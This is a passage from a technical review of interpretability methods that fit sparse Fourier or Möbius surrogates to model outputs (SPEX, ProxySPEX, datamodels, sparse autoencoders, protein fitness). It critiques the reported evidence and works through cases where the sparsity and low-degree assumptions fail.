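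| | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| | 16–31 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| | 32–63 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | |

For the longest reviews, 82 terms predict the output better than a linear fit with more than a thousand terms. This is good evidence that a short list of interactions can reproduce around 70 per cent of the variance under uniform masks, but it doesn't show that the same list would reach 90 per cent with a better method. On DROP, R² is between 0.48 and 0.67, so about a third to a half of the variance is unexplained.

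Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^(−100) per cent of the coefficients in SPEX's surrogates are non-zero. This percentage is so small mostly because there are 2^n possible coefficients. With 768 bins, SPEX can find only several hundred terms, and any list of that length is a tiny fraction of 2^500.

The number of terms falls from 370 to 82 as reviews get longer, but this doesn't show that the model uses fewer interactions on long reviews. The unexplained variance rises while the number of bins stays the same, so the background in each bin rises. If the energy is also spread over more words, each coefficient shrinks and more of them become indistinguishable from the background. DistilBERT also reads at most 512 tokens. If the software truncated the longest reviews there, most of their words had no effect on the score, and we would not expect the number of terms to keep growing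 with length.

The missing variance could come from small coefficients, from sets of more than five features, or from errors in the estimated coefficients. The errors probably contribute little, because with about 30,000 masks and 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, errors in 100 coefficients should total only about 0.1 per cent of the variance. Most of the missing variance must therefore come from sets that SPEX did not find.

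Some of these sets are small. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate with all sets of up to three sentences reached an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. SPEX therefore missed at least 5 per cent of the variance from sets within its size limit. On inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, even a surrogate with only single sentences and pairs did slightly better than SPEX. On longer inputs, the larger fits take too much computation, so the table cannot show how much of the missing variance belongs to small sets. One could estimate the average degree without fitting a surrogate by flipping single features, as described earlier.

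### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of model calls per input are too many for a large language model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by fitting decision trees to the masked outputs and then reading the interactions off the trees. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It draws uniform masks and runs the model on them.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees, which are a sum of many small decision trees. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Cross-validation chooses the number of trees and a maximum depth of three, five or unlimited.
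3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keeps the largest.
4. It refits these coefficients to the model's outputs if this improves the cross-validated error.

The third step is exact for a given set of trees. A leaf is a constant, so it has only a coefficient for the empty set. At a node that splits on feature i, let A(S) be the coefficients of the branch for masks that hide i, and B(S) those of the branch for masks that keep it. The node then has the coefficients

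F(S) = (A(S) + B(S))/2 and F(S with i) = (A(S) − B(S))/2.

The earlier function, which equals 4 if the mask keeps both of two features and 0 otherwise, can be written as a tree that splits on feature 1 first and, if the mask keeps it, on feature 2. The second split has leaves 0 and 4, which gives a constant of 2 and a coefficient of −2 for feature 2. Combining these with the constant 0 from the other branch gives F(∅) = 1, F({1}) = −1, F({2}) = −1 and F({1,2}) = 1, as before. For a sum of trees, adding the corresponding coefficients of each tree gives the coefficients of the sum.

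The trees do not need a fixed limit on interaction size, because cross-validation can choose unlimited depth. They rely instead on a new assumption, hierarchy. At each split, the fitting procedure chooses the feature that most reduces the error at that point, so it finds the interaction {1,2} easily if feature 1 has an effect of its own. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that trees learn staircase functions for this reason, and their own simulations show that boosted trees do worse on sparse functions without hierarchy.

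Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 long reviews and on 50 inputs each from HotpotQA, DROP and MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For MS-COCO, the model was CLIP, and each input had 60 to 85 features: 48 image patches plus the words of the caption. For the question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and DROP, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model used for SPEX, so it is unclear whether these results extend to a larger language model.

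The ProxySPEX experiments used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n masks, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review (n = 300). On average across datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of LASSO with single features. For sentiment and image captions, it matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the model calls. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

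SPEX itself did poorly with these budgets and was competitive with LASSO only at the upper end. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beats linear fits even with few masks. The two papers share most of their authors but used different budgets and selections of inputs.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of all the coefficients in the fitted trees. This supports sparsity only in the part of the model's output that the trees capture, because the comparison is with the trees and not with the model.

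### How strong is the hierarchy?

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues listed the feature sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each set, they computed the fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also on the list. They call the average of these fractions the direct subset rate. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three sets score 1 and the last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

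On 20 samples from the sentiment and image-captioning tasks, the rate was above 80 per cent for every k tested. But single features count towards this rate, and each one scores 1 as long as the empty set is on the list. A list with the empty set, 159 single features and 40 pairs would therefore have a rate of 80 per cent even if none of the features in the pairs were listed individually.

A second measure in the appendix gives stronger evidence. It counts a set only if the set can be built up one feature at a time with every intermediate set on the list. Close to 100 per cent of interactions met this condition in both tasks. The result is more informative for reviews of 256 to 512 words than for image captions. The captions have only 60 to 85 features, so a list of 200 terms may include every feature on its own, and then every pair passes. A third measure requires all subsets of a set to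 be on the list, and the share that passed fell somewhat as k grew.

The coefficients came from SPEX, which Butler and colleagues ran until its R² exceeded 0.9. In the earlier experiments, SPEX averaged only 0.76 on reviews of this length, so reaching 0.9 would take more masks or easier reviews. The measurement therefore describes cases where a surrogate with small interactions works well. For other outputs, hierarchy could be weaker in the part that such a surrogate doesn't explain.

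Part of the hierarchy also comes from the choice of basis. An AND of three features is a single term in the Möbius basis but perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier basis. A high rate of hierarchy in the Fourier basis suggests that the model's interactions resemble ANDs and ORs more than parities. ProxySPEX relies on this hierarchy, but it does not mean that each smaller set has a separate role in the model.

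### Correcting the errors of a surrogate

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, try to correct for this. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees, then uses the fact that interaction scores are additive:

interaction in f = interaction in f̂ + interaction in (f − f̂).

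The trees f̂ give the first part exactly. The second is estimated from the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions on the sampled masks. Thies and colleagues also found a faster way to calculate interactions from deep trees. The method in ProxySPEX can produce up to about 4^d coefficients for a tree of depth d, while the computation in theirs grows only with the number of nodes for each interaction of interest. Across 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and graphs, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

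The correction works best for single features and becomes noisy for larger interactions. Thies and colleagues show that, for Shapley interactions of up to k features, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, the number of masks should be much greater than n^(k−1), which is 10,000 for triples among 100 features and 100 million for sets of five. With hundreds of features, an analyst therefore usually has to accept the trees' interactions uncorrected, and the main check on them is prediction accuracy on new masks.

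*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), by another group, includes a small comparison that uses attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B as features instead of words. A method that doesn't model interactions found important heads for mathematics about as well with 300 model evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations on a similar task, so this comparison tests ProxySPEX on a small budget rather than replicating its results.

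### Do the interactions match human judgement?

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, so Kang and colleagues could check the interactions against these labels as well as measuring R². They took the ten strongest interactions for each input and calculated what share of each interaction's members were labelled sentences. SPEX had a higher average share than surrogates that included all sets of up to three sentences, for every number of training masks they tried. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

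This score shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it is a weak test of interactions because a method can do well without finding any joint effect. For example, if the labelled sentences are a, b and c, a list with only the single features {a}, {b} and {c} gets a perfect score for its top three entries.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise the related objection that the human labels are a poor match for SPEX's Boolean interactions, because they don't show how the labelled items combine. They add that researchers find complex interactions between words or phrases hard to interpret, and that the group has tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Yu also co-wrote the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers.

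Sanchez and Yu grade interpretation methods on five kinds of evidence. SPEX gets "partial" for basic accuracy and relevance, for review by experts, and for transfer to other datasets. It gets "unaddressed" for whether different readers draw the same stable conclusions, and for whether its findings lead to predictions that new experiments confirm. Iterative random forests, a method that Yu helped develop and that inspired the grading scheme, get the highest overall grades. The assessment of SPEX is brief, and they present it as an illustration.

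In one small intervention, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The models had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time. For this model, SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

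Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was correct in 11.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". This was surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. This agrees with the negative scores, but because they removed the whole sentence, the result can't separate the effect of the three-word interaction from the effects of the single words.

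## Interactions among training examples, model components and protein mutations

The experiments described so far masked pieces of an input. An analyst can also leave examples out of a training set, switch off parts of a network, or mutate a protein and measure the result in a laboratory. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the analyst has to test separately whether a few small interactions are enough.

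### Predicting an output from the training set

A datamodel is a surrogate whose features are training examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fixed one test image at a time and defined f(S) as the margin on that image after training a new network on the set S. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Two networks trained on the same examples can differ by chance, so f(S) is an average over training runs.

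For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They then used LASSO to fit a linear surrogate for each of the 10,000 test images. On new random halves, the surrogates' predictions correlated with the true margins at above 0.99.

This correlation pools all the test images, which makes it much less informative than it looks. Suppose the average margin varies between test images with a standard deviation of 4, while each image's margin varies between training sets with a standard deviation of only 0.5. A surrogate that returned each image's average margin, regardless of the training set, would also have a correlation of 0.99.

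A second test avoids this problem. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 selected images from the full training set, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. Each test image's average margin cancels out when the change is calculated. The correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a set of satellite photographs. Sums of single effects therefore predict the effects of these removals well, even though the weights came from training sets with only half of the CIFAR-10 images and three-quarters of the satellite photographs.

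The evidence for sparsity is more mixed. For about half of the test images, removing roughly 200 well-chosen training images (0.4 per cent of the total) was enough to cause a wrong answer, so a small group can determine a prediction. LASSO also predicted better with 10,000 networks than an unpenalised fit did with 300,000. But fitting 50,000 weights to 300,000 noisy outputs without a penalty adds error equal to about a fifth of the noise variance, whether or not the true weights are sparse.

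### How much a linear datamodel misses

The best linear surrogate has an error equal to the energy on sets of two or more examples. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) estimated this energy without fitting a datamodel, by measuring noise stability at a few values of ρ and fitting a quadratic. The number of networks they need depends on the desired accuracy but not on the number of training examples.

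They trained networks on random halves of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 600 pairs of overlapping training sets for each value of ρ and ten runs per set. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated energy on sets of two or more training images was below 10 per cent of the total.

However, that total is the mean of f², which is the squared mean plus the variance. If an image has an average margin of 3 and a variance of 1, the mean of f² is 10, and the entire variance is only 10 per cent of it. A linear datamodel could then meet the 10 per cent mark by predicting only the average margin.

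Saunshi and colleagues also found that the linear fit appeared best for images that the networks classified confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worst near the decision boundary. They leave the explanation to future work. The same issue may explain part of the pattern, because a confident prediction has a large squared mean, which makes any missed variance look small.

The estimates are also noisy. Changing the values of ρ from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.1 gave a similar but not identical ranking of the test images, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

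### Interactions created by the output scale

Suppose two training examples each add 4 to the log-odds of the correct answer, with no interaction between them. If we measure the probability instead, an interaction can appear, and its sign depends on the starting point:

| Log-odds with neither example | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Pair interaction in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
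| −6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.64 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.64 |

In all three rows, the examples contribute independently to the log-odds. The interaction comes only from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability, which makes the examples appear to reinforce each other in the first row and duplicate each other in the last.

Saunshi and colleagues give an example in which a network classifies a test image correctly if its training set contains more than half of a group of related images. If the group has 100 images and all are present, removing any one doesn't change the answer, but removing 50 does. They prove that if each image is present with a probability above one half, the effect of removing a group can exceed the sum of the images' individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. If a smooth S-shaped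 curve replaces the sharp threshold, converting the probability of a correct classification to log-odds gives a weighted sum with no interactions.

This may explain part of the success of linear datamodels, since Ilyas and colleagues fitted margins rather than probabilities or the share of correct answers. A claim that a function is low-degree has to specify the scale, and which scale to use depends on the question. Predicting how often the network will be right requires the interactions in the probability, while the log-odds may be better for studying how evidence combines inside the network.

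### Redundant and synergistic training images

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to look for interactions in the same 300,000 training runs, published by Ilyas and colleagues, for 60 test images, six from each class. With n = 50,000 features, there are 1.25 billion pairs. The runs provide only 0.38 × n·log₂ n masks, compared with 2 to 8 × n·log₂ n in their experiments on text and captions.

They converted the results to Möbius coefficients and classified the strongest pairs as redundant or synergistic. If both training images belong to the test image's class, a pair with a negative coefficient is redundant, because the second image adds less once the first is present, and a pair with a positive coefficient is synergistic. The signs reverse if at least one of the images belongs to another class, since such images tend to lower the margin.

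The redundant pairs mostly consist of images that resemble the test image. This is useful evidence because the fitted trees' only input was a list of which images were in each training set. The synergistic pairs are harder to judge. Butler and colleagues say these pairs often contribute complementary features, but call their definition of synergy a heuristic. For one test image of a frog, the top "synergistic" pair consists of redundant bird images, which they attribute to strong interactions in larger sets.

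By definition, the Möbius coefficient of a pair of images compares networks trained on both images, one image and none, but every network in the data was trained on about 25,000. This mismatch does not matter if the surrogate has no sets larger than pairs, because the coefficient then equals the pair's average joint effect over random halves of the training set. If the surrogate includes larger sets, as in the frog example, the coefficient depends on extrapolation to nearly empty training sets. The case study also reports only the strongest interactions, so it does not show what share of the variance all pairs together explain.

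### Attention heads

In a second case study, Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They examined three layers at a time (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each experiment had 96 heads as features. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, which they measured for 5,000 random sets of heads.

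They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both LASSO with single heads and the best of 5,000 random choices, for every group of layers and at every pruning level tested. This suggests that the interactions help predict which heads the model can do without. However, with only 111 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, although comparing methods on the same questions reduces the error of the difference.

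The surrogates also show more energy on interactions in deeper layers, especially on interactions between heads in the same layer. Two choices in the experiment could contribute to such interactions:

- **Rescaling:** when some heads in a layer are off, Butler and colleagues multiply the combined output of the others to compensate. Each head's contribution then depends on how many of its neighbours are on. If the heads otherwise simply added up, this would move about 3 per cent of the variance into interactions, all within the layer.
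- **Accuracy:** the model answers each question correctly or incorrectly, so the value function has a threshold for every question. As with the related training images, thresholds create interactions even if the heads' contributions to the logits add up.

The rescaling is the same at every depth, so it does not by itself explain the increase. The thresholds might explain it if heads in late layers move answers closer to or further from the decision boundary. Repeating the measurement with logits would help separate the two explanations.

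### Interactions among learned features

Attention heads are fixed parts of a network. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in a network's internal activations and represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. These directions are usually called features too, but they are active to varying degrees rather than on or off.

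An ordinary sparse autoencoder sums learned features and has no interaction terms. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of two and three features to the sum. For example, if features for "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a direction for "Starbucks". All pair and triple terms are built from a small number of shared patterns, typically 64 for each order. Because the architecture has no terms for sets of four or more features, it cannot be used to test whether larger interactions matter.

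Koromilas and colleagues tested whether including interactions between pairs and triples of learned features improves the description of a language model's activations, and found little sign that it does. They compared versions with and without interactions in twelve combinations of language model and training method. The reconstruction error was lower with interactions in three cases, higher in seven and equal in two. Most of the differences were small. However, the interaction terms raised the average score by about 8 per cent in a different test, which used single learned features to identify properties of a text such as its topic or language. This suggests that moving some combinations into separate terms makes the individual features cleaner.

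Koromilas and colleagues also counted interactions between learned features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Of about 50 million pairs, 292,361 (0.6 per cent) had more than negligible strength. The architecture did not strictly require this kind of sparsity. But the strength measures only the size of the learned weights, and it has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features are active together. A pair with a large weight contributes nothing if its features are never active together.

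They asked another language model to rate how well each pair's interaction matched a combination of its two concepts for 70,000 of the pairs, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. They also tried to steer GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. Steering moved the intended word up the model's ranking of next words in 71 per cent of 324 prompts. They steered by adding the two features' individual directions without the product term, so the result supports the quality of the single features but does not test the effect of the interaction terms.

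### Proteins

For proteins, the features are positions in the amino-acid chain, and f is a measured property such as brightness or binding strength. Biologists call f a fitness function and interactions between mutations epistasis. If each position can hold one of two amino acids, the mathematics is the same as for masks. With all 20 amino acids, four positions give 160,000 variants. Laboratories can measure that many, so the true function is sometimes known almost completely.

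Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, modelled fitness as a sum of terms, one for each position, that depend only on that position and a few neighbours. With 100 two-state positions and neighbourhoods of five, at most 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 of the 2^100 coefficients are non-zero, and none of these involve more than five positions. They tested this sparsity assumption using neighbourhoods taken from molecules' three-dimensional structures, and could predict how many measurements were needed to recover two real protein fitness functions and one RNA fitness function.

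Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 laboratory datasets. The effects of single positions and pairs, plus a simple curve for the measuring instrument's limited range, explained a median of 96 per cent of the variance and more than 92 per cent in every dataset. The functions were also sparse, with between 6 and 44 terms enough for an R² of 0.9 in every dataset except GB1, whose four positions researchers had chosen because they interact strongly.

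Park and colleagues extrapolate that 100 positions with two states each would need about 10,000 terms, far fewer than the 10^30 possible sequences. However, the largest dataset used for the extrapolation has 160,000 sequences. They also selected the terms from a model that only includes interactions among up to three positions, so the counts omit any higher-order interactions.

Earlier studies had often found many high-order interactions. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019) measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations that separate two fluorescent proteins, and found many interactions in large sets, although only a small fraction of the possible ones. Two features of the analysis can inflate such counts:

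- **The reference sequence.** Biologists often measure each mutation's effect relative to one natural protein. This is the Möbius basis with the natural protein in place of the fully masked input, so measurement noise grows with the size of the set. Park and colleagues instead average over all sequences, as the Fourier basis does.
- **The measurement scale.** Instruments have a lower and an upper limit. If mutations add up in their effect on a protein's stability but the instrument's reading levels off, interactions appear in the reading just as they did in the probability of a correct answer.

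Fitting a curve to remove the second effect can also hide real interactions. An AND of ten features is a step function of the number of features present, so a flexible enough curve can reproduce it from a sum of single-feature terms. Park and colleagues use a simple curve, which limits this problem, but their 96 per cent still applies to the sum and the curve together.

Results from prediction tasks also show the limits of low-order models. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (2021) reports that linear models predict fitness functions poorly and that adding pairs improves them. In *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, the method of Park and colleagues gave a decent first-order fit for GB1, despite its strong interactions, but did less well on a virus protein with mutations across 28 positions. More positions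 allow more interactions but also leave a smaller share of the variants measured, and either could explain the poorer result.

A neural network trained on proteins may not be low-degree even if the real protein is. In *On recovering higher-order interactions from protein language models*, Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024) applied a sparse Fourier transform to ESM2, a language model for amino-acid sequences. The model's sparsity varied between proteins and between groups of positions. In two test cases with ten positions, using 7 million of about 10^13 possible sequences, the recovered interactions gave an R² of 0.72 where the function was sparser and 0.66 where it was denser. As with SPEX on long texts, they left about a third of the variance unexplained.

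### Variance explained by order

Few of these studies report the share of variance explained by sets of up to one, two and three features. The closest comparison is between the short texts from the *SPEX* experiments and the protein measurements:

| Function | Up to order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews with 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Answers to HotpotQA questions with 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
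| Protein measurements, median of 20 datasets, with a fitted curve | | 0.96 | |

The table omits training examples and attention heads. For training examples, Saunshi and colleagues divide by the mean square instead of the variance, and Ilyas and colleagues report correlations. For attention heads, the energy shares describe the fitted surrogate, not the model itself.

Pairwise interactions are enough for sentiment and for most of the proteins, but they leave more than a third of the variance unexplained in HotpotQA, the question-answering task. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the protein result includes a fitted curve and the text results do not. Adding such a curve to the HotpotQA surrogates would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from the output scale and how much comes from sentences the model has to combine.

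## What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

A surrogate that leaves a third of the variance unexplained, as SPEX's did on many of the longer texts, could be missing one large interaction or thousands of small ones, or the outputs could be noisy. R² does not distinguish these causes, and some violations of the assumptions barely lower it.

### Parity, counting and other high-degree functions

Ren and colleagues list five cases in which they would not expect a network to have sparse interactions. They work in the Möbius basis, and some of the cases look very different in the Fourier basis:

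| Case | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every output | Every set, with larger errors on larger sets | Every set, with small errors of the same typical size |
| Output depends on whether the mask keeps an odd number of features | Every set, with magnitude 2^k for k features | One, on the set of all features |
| OR of many features | Every non-empty subset of them, with magnitude 1 | Every subset of them, with small magnitudes |
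| Sine of a sum over the features | Every set, in general | Every set, in general |
| Task that needs every input, such as the parity of the ones in a string | Every subset of the ones | One, on the set of ones |

The last row assumes that masking turns a digit into 0. Both parity functions have a single Fourier term, so they violate the low-degree assumption but not the sparsity assumption. In the Möbius basis, the parity of ten features has 386 coefficients above the usual threshold of 5 per cent of the largest coefficient.

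Ren and colleagues argue that large ORs do little harm. A network might recognise the sky if any one of many patches is blue, and an analyst can treat that OR as a single concept. Once that OR is separated out, the rest of the output is likely to be sparse.

The sine is a problem only if each feature changes the angle enough. If every kept feature adds an angle θ, a set of k features has a Möbius coefficient of at most (2·sin(θ/2))^k. This bound is 0.03 for pairs and 0.005 for triples when θ is 10 degrees, but it grows with k when θ is above 60 degrees.

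For the last case, Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1,000 random strings of ten digits until it labelled all of them correctly. The high values of p mentioned earlier come from this network and show that its output collapses when digits are missing. But Ren and colleagues did not report how many interactions the network had, so the experiment does not directly confirm that the interactions were non-sparse.

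A value function that depends only on how many features the mask keeps can have low or high degree. The count itself has degree one because it is a sum of single-feature terms. A function that equals 1 only when the mask keeps exactly five of ten features is much harder to approximate with low-degree terms. Single features explain none of its variance, and sets of six or more account for 66 per cent, so the best surrogate using sets of up to five features has an R² of 0.34.

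For text generators, Kang and colleagues measure how likely the model is to give its original answer when parts of the input are hidden. When the answer is a count, this is closer to testing for that exact number than to measuring the count. Suppose the answer is "ten" because ten passages each mention an accident. Hiding any of them makes "ten" wrong, so for a model that counts perfectly, the probability of "ten" is an AND of ten features, high only when all ten passages are present. If the log-probability of "ten" instead falls in proportion to the square of the number of missing passages, single features and pairs describe it exactly.

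SPEX finds nothing on the parity of 20 features because its decoder cannot identify sets of more than five features. The trees in ProxySPEX have no such limit, but they cannot start growing because no single split reduces their error. Both methods get an R² of about zero, so the user can tell that the surrogate is useless, but not that one term would have been enough to represent the function.

### When two large coefficients share a bin

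SPEX can also miss small interactions if their coefficients fall in the same bin. It grew out of an algorithm that *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) illustrates with four features and four non-zero coefficients: 2 for {2}, 4 for {2,3}, 1 for {1,3} and 1 for {1,2,3,4}. The algorithm sorts these sets into bins twice, once by which of features 3 and 4 they contain and once by which of features 1 and 2 they contain.

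In the first sorting, {2} is the only set in its bin with a non-zero coefficient, so the algorithm can identify it. In the second, {2} and {2,3} share a bin with a total of 6. The algorithm can subtract the coefficient of {2}, which is 2, from that total, leaving only {2,3}. The guarantee assumes that the sets with non-zero coefficients are chosen uniformly at random and are few compared with 2^n.

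If neither coefficient is alone in any bin, the decoder has to work with the mixture. Suppose the labels of features 1 to 4 are 01, 10, 10 and 01. The sets {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} then all have the label 11. Let the coefficients of {1,2} and {3,4} both be 3, that of {1,3} be 0.1 and that of {2,4} be zero. Reversing a feature changes the sign of every set that contains it:

| Feature reversed | {1,2} | {3,4} | {1,3} | Total in the bin |
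|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 1 | −3 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total changes sign for features 1 and 3, so the decoder identifies the set as {1,3}. The label is also correct. A decoder that checked only the signs and the label would correct the signs of the five totals, average them, and report a coefficient of 1.3, thirteen times the true value. It would miss the two large interactions.

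SPEX catches this error with a further check, which requires a correlation above 0.9 between the sign pattern and the totals. Here the correlation is only 0.48, so SPEX reports nothing from this bin. If the coefficients of {1,2} and {3,4} were 3 and −3, they would cancel in the unreversed total, leaving 0.1, while the other four totals would be about 6 in magnitude. The decoder compares the signs of those four totals with the sign of the unreversed total, so the tiny coefficient of {1,3} would determine whether it read {1,2} or {3,4}. If one coefficient were clearly larger, the signs would follow it, and the decoder would find the right set but misestimate its coefficient.

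New random labels usually separate two given sets, since the probability that both land in the same one of 256 bins is 1/256. But for some functions, no choice of labels helps. An AND of nine features has 512 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, one for each subset. Because the nine features have eight-bit labels, some group of those labels must add up to zero modulo 2. Switching the membership of every feature in that group turns any subset into another with the same label. Every coefficient therefore shares its bin with at least one other of the same magnitude, so SPEX has no isolated coefficient to subtract first.

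### Many small effects

Too many coefficients also share each bin if a function has too many of similar size. For example, a model might rate the tone of a 1,000-sentence report, with each sentence shifting the rating by the same small amount. With 256 bins for each set of labels, about four sentences fall in each bin. If the decoder succeeds only when a coefficient is alone in its bin, repeated subtraction recovers the coefficients of about 70 sentences, for an R² of about 0.07.

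A linear regression on the same 43,008 masks would recover all 1,000 effects, so the search causes the failure, not the complexity of the function. The random labels determine which 70 sentences SPEX finds, and a second run would return a mostly different list.

The list would be misleading even if the estimates were perfect. A reader might conclude that the rating depends on the 70 listed sentences, although each of the other 930 matters just as much. Removing ten listed sentences from the report would change the rating by only 1 per cent of the difference between the ratings for the intact and fully masked inputs.

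### The same fact in several places

Documents often repeat a fact, and a model that needs it only once then computes an OR. If m passages each state the fact and the output is 1 when at least one remains, uniform masks give:

| Number of copies | Masks that hide every copy | Variance of the output | Effect of removing one copy from the intact input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.19 | 0 |
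| 3 | 12.5% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0 |

SPEX or ProxySPEX can find the OR when there are two or three copies of a fact, because its variance is large enough. With ten copies, the variance is as small as that of an AND of ten, so a surrogate can leave out the fact entirely and still have a high R², even though the answer depends on it.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often the facts needed to answer a question are repeated in long documents with text, tables and charts. Of 154 test questions from one benchmark, 19.5 per cent had an exact copy of a required fact outside the passages the benchmark lists as evidence. In a slightly larger sample of questions about financial reports, the share was 54 per cent. A language model annotated the questions, and two people checked 60 of them across the two benchmarks. They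 found a few copies the model had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

For each of four models, Yuan and colleagues then took questions that the model had answered correctly and whose evidence had copies, and masked the evidence. Between 76 and 94 per cent of the answers stayed correct when they masked only the listed evidence, compared with 20 to 53 per cent when they masked every known copy. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but the difference was large for all four. The answers that stayed correct with every known copy masked may come from undetected copies, the model's prior knowledge or guesses.

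Removing one feature at a time badly underestimates the importance of repeated evidence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of language models. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, because its clone can do the same work.

One solution is to treat all copies of a fact as a single feature, which turns the OR into a single-feature effect. Yuan and colleagues tried this with copies they detected automatically, and it closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking the listed evidence and masking every annotated copy. But masking cannot show which copy the model used, since either is sufficient. Their method also excludes questions that aggregate over a whole document, such as how many line plots a report contains, because no single region establishes the answer.

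### Noisy outputs

A value function based on sampled answers has random errors even if the model's underlying probabilities follow a simple rule. For example, suppose the probability of a correct answer averages 0.5 over masks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A surrogate should explain a variance of 0.01, but a single sampled answer, scored as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25. Even a surrogate that predicted every probability exactly would have an R² of only 0.04 against these answers. To raise the maximum R² to 0.9, the analyst would have to average 216 answers for every mask.

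Sampling noise can lower R² even when the sparsity and low-degree assumptions both hold. Running the model twice on the same masks separates noise from missing interactions, because the mean squared difference between the two runs is twice the noise variance. Using log-probabilities avoids sampling noise. Kang and colleagues did this for the trolley problem, taking the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "True" and "False".

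The first non-sparse case Ren and colleagues describe is this kind of noise in the Möbius basis, where the noise grows with the size of the set. In the Fourier basis, noise makes SPEX miss more weak coefficients, while a method with a low threshold reports more false coefficients.

### Large interactions without smaller ones

ProxySPEX depends on hierarchy, and Butler and colleagues tested this dependence with a function that has no hierarchy. They drew ten random sets of five features, gave each set a random Fourier coefficient between −1 and 1, and set all other coefficients to zero. For comparison, they built a second function in which every subset of such sets also had a random coefficient. They fitted boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and LASSO to both functions.

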